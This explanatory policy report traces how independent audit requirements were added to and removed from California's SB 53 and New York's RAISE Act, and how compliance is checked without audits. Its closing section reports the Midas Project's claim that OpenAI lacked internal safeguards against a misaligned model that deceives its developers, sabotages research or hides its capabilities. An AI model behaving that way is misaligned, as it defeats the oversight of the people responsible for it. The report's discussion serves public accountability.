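Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The version of SB 53 he introduced in February 2025 mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and its lack of an audit requirement disappointed some AI safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). After the governor's working group published its final report in June, Wiener expanded the bill to make large developers publish their safety frameworks. He called the new language a "working draft" and invited comments.

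The July 8 version still did not require an audit. A developer would have had to make disclosures about a new model's risk assessment only if it hired an outside assessor. The developer would then have had to publish the results, how much time and access the assessor had before release, and whether the assessor was independent. It would also have had to disclose any limits it placed on the assessment or on what the assessor could tell the public or the government. The working group had recommended similar disclosures.

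### What the committee added

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the audit requirement as section 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and Wiener accepted it along with the committee's other amendments. From January 1, 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an "independent third-party auditor" at least once a year. The bill then defined a large developer as one that had passed its computing threshold and had annual revenue above $100 million. The enacted law raised the revenue figure to $500 million.

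The auditor's report had to cover two things:

- whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, and any instances of substantial noncompliance during the previous year;
- any part of the framework that was too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The clause did not mention staff interviews or access to the models, and it set no assurance level. Each audit team would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The committee did not define "independent", so a firm that also sold the developer other services might have qualified.

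The developer would have kept the full audit report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing the audit. The summary would have had to "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome of the audit, which resembles the standard wording of an opinion on a company's accounts. The Attorney General could have shared the summaries with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the summaries would have been exempt from California's public records law. The public would have learned about the audits only through an annual report in which the Attorney General combined the findings and left out the companies' names.

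That secrecy would have undercut one of the committee's own arguments. In its analysis, the committee quoted the working group's prediction of a "race to the top", which depends on people being able to see which companies are behind. If the annual report had shown that auditors found substantial noncompliance at two of six developers, customers, investors and job applicants could not have told which two. The four that had kept their promises would have gained little unless they published their own audits.

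The penalties were also small. An auditor that knowingly misrepresented or omitted a material fact would have faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which was probably less than the audit fee. A developer that knowingly skipped its audit would have faced up to $100,000, or more if the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

The July bill also barred large developers from signing contracts that prevented certain outside firms from warning the Attorney General about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The ban covered firms that helped assess or manage catastrophic risk, which would probably have included auditors. An auditor alarmed by its findings could then have told the state much more than a high-level summary would contain.

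### A narrower audit than SB 1047's

| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53, committee amendments (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the developer's main safety duties under the law | Substantial compliance with the developer's own framework, and the framework's clarity |
| What the Attorney General gets | A redacted report, and the full report on request | A high-level summary |
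| What the public gets | A redacted report | Combined findings without company names |
| Auditor's maximum penalty | Apparently $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one | $10,000 |

Under the committee's clause for SB 53, auditors would not have had to answer SB 1047's hardest questions, about "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". In the earlier example of the two-day test for biological-weapons assistance, if the developer's framework promised the test and staff ran it before every release, an SB 53 auditor would have reported compliance without deciding whether two days was enough. If the framework promised only "thorough testing", the auditor would have reported that the promise was too vague to check.

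That second finding was new in SB 53, and it would have discouraged developers from writing frameworks too vague to violate, but not from making clear promises that demanded little of them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, accepted that companies would set their own rules. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), she described the bill as based on developers "defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then having to follow them.

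The word "substantially" narrowed the audit further. If an auditor had found that three of 40 transfers of model weights lacked a second manager's approval, they would have had to list all three under SB 1047 but could have left them out as too minor under SB 53.

In its analysis, the committee wanted an auditing industry able to evaluate "whether appropriate methodologies are being used" to reduce catastrophic risk, but its clause would not have required auditors to judge whether a developer's methods were adequate. The narrower task had an advantage for a first audit law, because two competent auditors with the same records are much more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on whether it was good enough.

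### Why 2030?

The committee cited the working group's recommendations and compared a developer that checks itself to a student who grades their own exam. It wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". It also acknowledged the concern, raised in comments on the working group's draft, that there were too few qualified auditors. Opponents had said the same about three other California bills on AI auditing, two of them by Bauer-Kahan.

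The committee's answer was a start date of 2030, which it said would give the market a "four-year runway". It argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when ordinary commercial demand does not. If a law guarantees that every large developer will need an auditor in 2030, accounting firms and testing organizations have a reason to hire and train people before then.

This is sensible, but firms would have had little reason to invest in audits if they expected the legislature to repeal or postpone the requirement. The bill also did nothing to create demand before 2030, for example by requiring smaller trial audits, so auditors might have reached the deadline with little practice.

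The committee also claimed that, according to the working group, independent audits could have "altered the trajectory of the climate crisis" if the energy industry had adopted them earlier. In the passage the committee quoted, the working group said more cautiously that third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions. The committee also wrongly described New York's RAISE Act as requiring independent audits. New York's legislators had removed that requirement before they passed the bill.

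The committee's own analysis contained the strongest argument against waiting until 2030 to start audits. It cited projections that the computing power used to train some models would grow a hundredfold between 2026 and 2030. The committee also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in 2024 that AI able to match humans at almost all mental tasks might be "a few thousand days" away. If these forecasts were even roughly right, the first audits would have come after several generations of much more powerful models. A year earlier, when it amended SB 1047, the same committee had proposed starting audits in 2028.

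Some supporters of audits made a similar complaint in online discussions of the bill. They doubted that the industry needed four years, since the large accounting firms could start sooner and bring in technical experts. One also worried that, because California already had a requirement, other legislatures might not pass one that took effect earlier.

### Objections at the July hearing

Wiener accepted the audit requirement but said little about it. In his opening statement to the committee on July 16, he described the bill's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers without mentioning audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Later in the hearing he said there was "a disagreement about audits", which had come up in the Judiciary Committee the night before.

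Ronak Daylami, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, said it was "heavily concerned" about the audit. "Cost aside", she argued, nobody understood the technology better than its developers, so "creating a cottage industry for auditing" would not make anyone safer. She also corrected the committee's mistake about the RAISE Act. A representative of TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill without mentioning audits. The Computer and Communications Industry Association told the committee that it agreed with the Chamber and TechNet.

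Daylami's argument is a better objection to an adequacy review than to the proposed audit. An outsider needs deep technical knowledge to judge whether a biological-weapons test is good enough, but much less to find out whether staff ran the test before the release, as the developer promised in its framework. The committee wanted outsiders because developers have a reason to judge themselves leniently, not because outsiders understood the models better. Her point about cost might have been stronger, but she gave no figures. The written objections in the committee's analysis do not strengthen her case, because the trade associations sent them before the committee proposed the audit.

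Committee member Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, voted for SB 53 that day but warned that her support might not last. She urged Wiener to work through his differences with the opposition over the next two months, and to look at Newsom's veto message to make sure the governor could support the bill. Wiener had already told the committee that, because of the veto, he needed to make sure the administration was "on board".

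Bloomberg Law reported that the committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 0; the committee later recorded the vote as 10 to 0.

### The September amendments

The Assembly amended SB 53 on Friday, September 5, and the new text had no audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the Assembly floor lists the audit's removal first among thirteen recent changes and gives no reason for any of them.

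Legislators may not have made all thirteen changes on September 5. The list includes an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a September 2 version already mentions the $500 million figure. Legislators probably did remove the audit requirement on September 5, though. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published the following week in the AI publication Transformer, describes the bill as having no audit requirements after amendments "last Friday."

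The same round of changes weakened other provisions that would have helped outsiders check on developers. It removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and reduced the disclosures about outside assessors to a summary of the extent of their involvement. A developer would no longer have to report whether an assessor was independent or what limits it had placed on the assessor's work.

The changes were so large that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee for another hearing on September 11. A second transcript, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that nobody mentioned the audit. Wiener left it out when he went through the main amendments. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had called independent audits "essential" eight weeks earlier, praised the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster.

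The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly then passed it by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Why did legislators remove it?

The only official explanation is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the second hearing. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns", and again listed the audit first. It gave this reason for all the changes together and did not discuss the audit separately.

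The explanation fits the other changes well. In July, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the bill covered, and the September text removed it. They also largely got the simpler definitions and fewer details in published frameworks that they wanted. On whistleblowers, the September text went further than they had asked. They had objected to defining contractors as employees, but had suggested another term that would have covered both groups. They had also asked legislators to require only a high-level summary of model evaluations and of third-party assessments, "if any", and to let developers publish it in the model cards they already produced. The final bill did almost exactly that. Removing the audit was therefore one of several changes that largely followed the trade associations' requests, and Daylami had objected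 to the audit on the record.

Removing the audits did not end the associations' opposition, if that was the aim. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Their September letter, as quoted in the floor analysis, also criticized the revenue threshold, the penalties and the whistleblower rules.

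The governor's staff also took part. Wiener told the committee on September 11 that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before taking the amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round of amendments came out of negotiations with the administration and stakeholders to address "good faith concerns about large developers". Neither said which changes the administration had asked for.

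The fear of a second veto is well documented, but its connection to the audit's removal is an inference. Newsom had not mentioned audits in his 2024 veto message. His staff might have objected to this one, or they might have wanted a bill that industry would oppose less strongly and let Wiener decide what to cut. The audit requirement was easy to give up because it would not have applied to developers until 2030, more than four years later.

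The vote counts suggest that Newsom's signature mattered more than support in the legislature. The committee had unanimously approved the bill with the audit in it, and the legislature had passed SB 1047, which required a much tougher audit, the year before. Irwin's warning shows that some votes were less secure than they looked, but even her support depended partly on the governor's.

Legislators may also have wanted to win over developers. The committee's July list of supporters included no major frontier developer. By September 11, Anthropic had endorsed the bill in a letter that describes provisions from the September text. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the quoted letter does not mention audits, so it does not show that Anthropic had asked for their removal or would have opposed the bill with them. The other large developers' positions are less clear. When Diane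 Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

The publication Transformer wrote that OpenAI's complaints about regulation "stifling innovation" looked even weaker now that the bill had no audit requirement and applied only to the state's biggest technology companies. It added that the case for Newsom to sign looked strong on paper. This was a judgment about the amendments' political effect, and Transformer did not report that OpenAI or Newsom had demanded them.

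The shortage of auditors is the weakest of the explanations for removing the audit requirement. The committee had cited it as the reason for delaying the audit until 2030, and nothing that happened between July and September made a shortage in 2030 more likely. Legislators who worried only about supply could have kept the delay, or let a state agency postpone the start if too few auditors were ready. The shortage may, however, have made the audit easier to argue against.

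The best-supported account is that Wiener gave up the audit requirement as part of a deal to reduce industry opposition and secure the governor's signature. It is unknown whether any one company, trade association or official insisted on the removal.

### Two meanings of "trust but verify"

The committee and Anthropic both cited the working group's phrase "trust but verify" but drew opposite conclusions about audits. In July, the committee used it to argue that publishing safety frameworks was not enough and that an independent auditor had to check whether developers followed them. In its September letter, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 put the principle into practice "through disclosure requirements" rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

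Anthropic's reading has some merit. When a developer publishes its framework and summaries of its tests, outsiders can compare the two and sometimes try the tests themselves on the released model. Employees who know that a published statement is false can report it, and the state can seek penalties. Anthropic also argued that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

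But Anthropic's reason for preferring disclosure does not count against the committee's proposed audit, which would have imposed no technical requirements. The audit would have measured each developer against its own written framework, which Anthropic agreed the law should make companies follow. The disagreement is over whether "verify" means that outsiders should be able to check a company's claims or that someone must check them. Published documents let outsiders check some claims, but they are much less useful for finding out whether staff skipped a promised test on a model that the company uses only internally.

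Before the committee added the audit, the bill's supporters had read "trust but verify" loosely. In a letter about the July 8 text, which had no audit, the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that SB 53 implemented that principle. They listed four of the working group's recommendations that the bill carried out, but independent verification was not among them: publishing safety frameworks, publishing test results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In July, the committee justified the audit by saying it followed the working group's recommendations, yet in September Billen told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to those recommendations.

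## How did New York's RAISE Act lose its audit requirement?

New York's legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. Some accounts attribute the removal to the rewrite Governor Hochul negotiated six months later, but the bill that reached her desk already lacked the requirement.

### The audit in the original bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025. According to MultiState, his memo on the bill listed four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the same bill in the Senate three weeks later.

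Section 1421(4) of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Bores introduced it, would have required a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has an identical clause. The requirement would have begun when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever came later. A company would have qualified once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them.

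Most of the clause matched SB 1047 almost word for word, including the "best practices" standard, the auditor's access to unredacted materials, the four elements of the signed report, and the publication of a redacted copy. Like SB 1047, it did not define independence or mention staff interviews or access to the models.

The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 1421, including a ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 would have required the same difficult judgment from auditors, but it listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and New York's bill had no such list. New York's bill also defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so an auditor would have had to consider the risks of some models that were never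 released to the public.

New York's bill placed weaker requirements on auditors than California's. It gave no agency the job of writing audit rules, so "best practices" would have remained the only standard, and it set no penalty for an auditor who misrepresented its findings.

Skipping an audit would have been riskier for developers under the New York bill, though, than under SB 1047, which would have imposed civil penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. New York's Attorney General could have sought a penalty for any violation of section 1421, up to 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation and up to 15 percent for later ones. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, a first violation could have cost $50 million. But the bill based the penalty on a spending figure that the developer would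 report with its annual audit report. A developer that skipped its first audit might never have reported that figure, leaving the Attorney General to argue over how to calculate the fine. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the audit.

The law would have taken effect 90 days after enactment. If Hochul had signed this text on December 19, 2025, the audit requirement would have begun in March 2026, almost two years before the one in Illinois.

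### When the audit disappeared

New York reprints an amended bill with a letter after its number, and the RAISE Act had two amended versions, print A and print B. Both houses passed print B, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces. Print B has no audit requirement, and its section 1421(4) instead covers safety incident reporting. The 2026 chapter amendment confirms that Hochul signed this version, because it repeals the text "as proposed in" Senate bill 6953-B and Assembly bill 6453-B.

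Legislators produced print A while the bill was in the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology, which sent it to the Committee on Codes on May 29. They produced print B while it was in Codes, which approved the bill on June 12, the day it passed. The heading of print B lists these committee steps, and LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453* gives the dates.

| Version | Date | Independent audit |
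|---|---|---|
| A6453 and S6953, as introduced | March 5 and March 27, 2025 | Annual |
| A6453-A | By May 29, 2025 | Uncertain |
| A6453-B | Between May 29 and June 12, 2025; signed December 19 | None |
| Chapter amendment (S8828 and A9449) | Introduced January 2026; signed March 27, 2026 | None |

Print B shows that the audit requirement was gone by June 12. Two sources suggest that print A still had it, although print A may already have dropped it. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an online post from December 2025, describes reading an "earlier A draft" that contained a third-party audit. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lists a text with yearly audits under the number A6453A.

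Both may have mistaken the original bill for a later version. Every provision they describe is in the bill as introduced, and Digital Policy Alert dates its text to March 5, before any amendments. The mistake would have been easy to make. A reader commenting on Zvi's *RTFB*, a blogger's close reading of the bill, noticed that the download link on the State Senate's website led to a bill's first version instead of its latest one.

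If the audit requirement was still in print A, legislators cut it in the last two weeks before the vote, when they were settling the final terms. Otherwise, they dropped it earlier, while the bill was still in its first committee.

### Where the conflicting accounts went wrong

The same confusion between versions probably explains why several published accounts are wrong. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* wrongly lists third-party audits among the requirements of the bill legislators had just passed. It also gives a maximum penalty of $30 million, which is in print B but not in the original bill, so the writer apparently combined two versions. The California committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 contains the same mistake about audits.

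Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the removal to the following year. The law firm writes that the "original RAISE Act" had an audit requirement and that the amended law "dropped this audit requirement entirely". That is true if "original" means the bill introduced in March 2025, but the act that Hochul signed no longer had the requirement. Cooley's next example, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, did survive until the chapter amendment, so a reader would naturally assume that both provisions were removed at the same time.

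The RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the legislature passed it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written within days of the vote, reported that recent amendments had removed two of the original bill's four main requirements, third-party review and whistleblower protections.

### Why did legislators remove it?

Bores explained why the whistleblower section was cut, but not why the audit was. MultiState quoted him as saying that his office believed New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in that section. That reasoning does not explain the audit's removal, because no other New York law required an audit. MultiState wrote that the audit had "raised concerns regarding costs and effectiveness for model developers", but it did not name anyone who had raised them or report that Bores or Gounardes agreed.

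Industry's allies objected specifically to the audit. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, singles out the "annual independent audits" in section 1421(4). The coalition argued that such reviews and testing requirements would add "considerable friction and delay" and create barriers to entry, especially for newer developers.

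The argument about delay is weak as applied to the audit. The bill required one audit a year, not tied to releases, and a developer did not need the auditor's approval to release a model. The coalition also warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a release, but nothing in the original text did. An audit could still have slowed a company indirectly, because managers who expected an auditor to question whether a model posed an unreasonable risk might have spent longer testing it and documenting their decision, which was presumably part of the purpose.

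The argument about newcomers is stronger, though it doesn't apply to most start-ups. A company that had spent less than $100 million on training frontier models would not have needed an auditor. But a new developer that had spent more, with little or no revenue, would have had the same duty as Google, and the cost would have taken a larger share of its budget.

Several other changes between the original bill and print B also favored developers, which suggests that legislators gave up the audit to reduce opposition. They deleted a clause that told courts to look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability. They made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model. They also replaced the percentage penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which lowered the maximum penalty for any developer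 that had spent more than $200 million on training.

But Print B kept two other provisions that industry opposed, the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The ban was a much heavier burden than an audit. If legislators dropped the audit to win votes or improve the chance of Hochul's signature, they evidently valued it less than the provisions they kept.

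The cuts also left outsiders less to check. The original bill required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough that a third party could "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. In print B, the protocol only had to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law, although the bill no longer gave third parties a role. Each year, the developer would review its own protocol and decide whether to change it.

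California's working group published its final report five days after New York's vote, so New York's legislators had only its March draft to consider when they dropped the audit.

### What the December negotiation changed

According to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, Hochul spoke that August of "seeking a balance". In September she said that it was hard when states had different rules, but that many companies should be adopting such controls themselves. The post also cites an October *New York Times* article in which the president of a technology trade association asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53.

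The legislature sent Hochul the bill on December 9. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) cites people who had reviewed her proposal that week to replace the whole text with one nearly identical to SB 53. MultiState wrote that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. She and Bores then agreed to use much of California's text but keep some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the end of her signing memo, where she described a new office to receive incident reports and wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement".

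Because the deal used SB 53 as its model, it was very unlikely to restore audits. California's legislators had cut their own audit requirement in September, so neither text under discussion had one. Bores would have had to persuade Hochul to accept a requirement his own colleagues had dropped, while she was threatening to veto the weaker bill they had passed. MultiState's account of the compromise does not mention any attempt to persuade her.

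Supporters outside the legislature were also on the defensive. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* lamented the loss of the audit ("Look at what they took from us!") but asked New Yorkers to defend the remaining provisions. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The spending shows that some investors strongly opposed such laws, but not that they had a role in removing the audit.

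National politics gave Hochul another reason to match California. Transformer reported that President Trump had said that week he would sign an executive order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, and that some people had suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. An audit requirement would have made New York's law differ from California's while the governor was trying to align them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

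But the chapter amendment also made it easier to add a workable audit later. It removed the ban that would have made auditors decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and instead required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which is much easier to audit. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, which could set rules for auditors.

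That office probably cannot require audits on its own. According to MultiState, the law allows the department to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The department could use this power to make developers publish more about the outside evaluators they already use. Hiring an auditor is a different kind of duty, and a developer would have a good argument that the legislature had not authorized the department to impose it.

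### Does New York require a single audit?

The chapter amendment, printed as Assembly bill 9449, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it does not require them to hire any. Capitol News Illinois wrongly reported in July 2026 that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

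The penalty clause also suggests that the law does not require audits. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. The clause sets no penalty for failing to obtain an audit, though it probably would if the law required one.

The error may come from the original bill, which would have required annual audits starting 90 days after a developer "first qualifies as a large developer". Someone who missed the word "annually" could conclude that the company needed only an initial audit. The final law also has a requirement that begins when a company becomes a large frontier developer. The company must file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two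 years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and no auditor has to check it.

### The 2026 bills to restore audits

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticized the final law for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to developers' discretion, and called for an amendment to make independent assessment mandatory. In January 2026, MultiState predicted that AI safety advocates would push both New York and California to add audit requirements.

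Gounardes proposed doing so on May 15, less than two months after Hochul signed the chapter amendment. His bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) numbered 10373, would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year. The verifier's report would cover four subjects:

- whether the developer complied with its safety framework, and any instances of noncompliance;
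- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions to its published documents were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk, or about its own compliance, are inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

The first two resemble the audit that a California Assembly committee added to SB 53 in July 2025, but without the word "substantially", so the verifier would have to report even minor breaches. The other two go further than California's clause. If a developer blacked out the score at which its framework calls for holding back a model, and claimed that the number was a trade secret, the verifier would see the number and assess whether the law allowed the company to hide it. If an executive had told reporters that the company tests every model before employees use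 it, but the records showed that staff had used one for a month before its test, the verifier would have to report the inconsistency.

This is still mainly a compliance audit. Like the SB 53 clause, it would not require anyone to judge whether a developer's promises are demanding enough.

Gounardes's bill addresses several problems that the original RAISE Act left unresolved. The developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result, and neither company could have a financial stake in the other. The verifier would get unredacted copies of the developer's published documents, its submissions to the state, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary of the report within 60 days, omitting anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. The Attorney General and the new office could inspect the full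 report, which would be exempt from New York's public records law. Developers that failed to comply would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The bill would phase in state control over who can serve as a verifier. Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier that met the rules on financial ties. By July 1, 2028, the office would have to write regulations for accrediting verifiers based on their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest. It would also have to specify how much access developers must provide and what a report must contain. From January 1, 2029, only accredited verifiers could prepare the annual report.

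California's committee had tried to solve the shortage of auditors by delaying every audit until 2030. Gounardes's bill would let verifiers gain experience while the state was still deciding how to accredit them, but the early reports might vary widely in quality. The bill would take effect 30 days after the RAISE Act does or 30 days after its own enactment, whichever is later, so the first annual duty could begin at the end of January 2027.

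Assemblymember Wright, a sponsor of the original RAISE Act, introduced the same text in the Assembly. The Assembly printed it as bill 11636 on July 29, three weeks after Illinois enacted its own audit requirement, and referred it to the Committee on Science and Technology (New York State Assembly, 2026).

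## How is compliance checked where no audit is required?

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, nobody outside a large developer has to check whether it follows its safety framework. The developer reports on itself. Outsiders can compare its published documents, employees can report violations, and the state's Attorney General can sue. SB 53 has worked this way since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will from January 2027.

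### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act's chapter amendment, have almost identical provisions on third parties. Both require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. The developer's report on each new model must summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved.

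A developer can meet both requirements without using an outside assessor, for instance by promising to hire one only when its safety staff think it would be useful. But if it promises that an outside laboratory will test each model before release, it has to keep that promise, because the law requires it to follow its own framework. A developer that doesn't want outside assessment therefore has a reason to promise none. Neither law defines "third-party evaluator", and neither requires the developer to disclose who paid the evaluator or what access the evaluator had.

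Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Contractors don't get these protections, and other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower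 section, as MultiState notes, so employees there depend on general labor law.

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's new AI office can also hold a hearing and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

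### A skipped test

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for biological-weapons assistance before every release. In March 2027, the company is about to release a new model, a competitor has just released one, and the testers need ten more days. A manager decides that the previous model's results are close enough, and the company releases the new model without the test.

The safety staff can see at once that no test log exists for the new model, and they may have the manager's messages. If one of them tells the Attorney General, the state can investigate and demand the company's records. But they may all stay silent because they accept the manager's reasoning or fear for their careers, and then the state may never have a reason to investigate.

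Outsiders have only the published report on the model. If it doesn't mention a biological-weapons test, a careful reader could notice on the day of release and ask why. But the report only has to summarize the company's assessments. If the company assessed an older model and writes that its "assessment found no significant increase in risk", readers can't tell which model it assessed. That statement might well be illegally misleading, but someone has to discover the discrepancy first. Researchers could test the released model themselves, but their results wouldn't reveal that the company had skipped its own test.

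The other reports these laws require probably wouldn't reveal a skipped test. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition covers events such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, not skipped tests. Neither law requires developers to keep their test logs. The only records they must keep are the passages they redact from published documents, which they must retain for five years.

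| Who could find out | When | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Before the release | The missing log and the manager's messages |
| Outside researchers | On release day, if at all | A gap between the framework and the published report |
| Attorney General | After a tip or an accident | An employee's account, then company records |
| Annual auditor | At the next audit | The list of releases, compared with test reports and logs |

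Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor would not need a tip to discover the problem, because they would ask for the test report on each of the year's releases and see that the March model's report was about its predecessor. A December audit would come nine months after the release, too late to keep the untested model off the market, but the prospect of it might have persuaded the manager to wait ten days.

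The auditor could also miss the problem by accepting the company's own summary of its testing. A compliance auditor would not object if the staff ran a poor test on time, or if the company had already dropped the test from its framework. Both laws let a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Weak promises limit audits in the same way. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to any particular protection. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with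 it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and expects Anthropic would pass an audit against it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project made one of the first public allegations that a company had broken SB 53, concerning GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that this was the first model it had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

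The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, this rating called for safeguards to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The disputed safeguards are for large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI. The company did introduce other safeguards for the public release, such as automated monitoring for customers who might be planning cyberattacks.

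OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but wrote that it meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Those experts included the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

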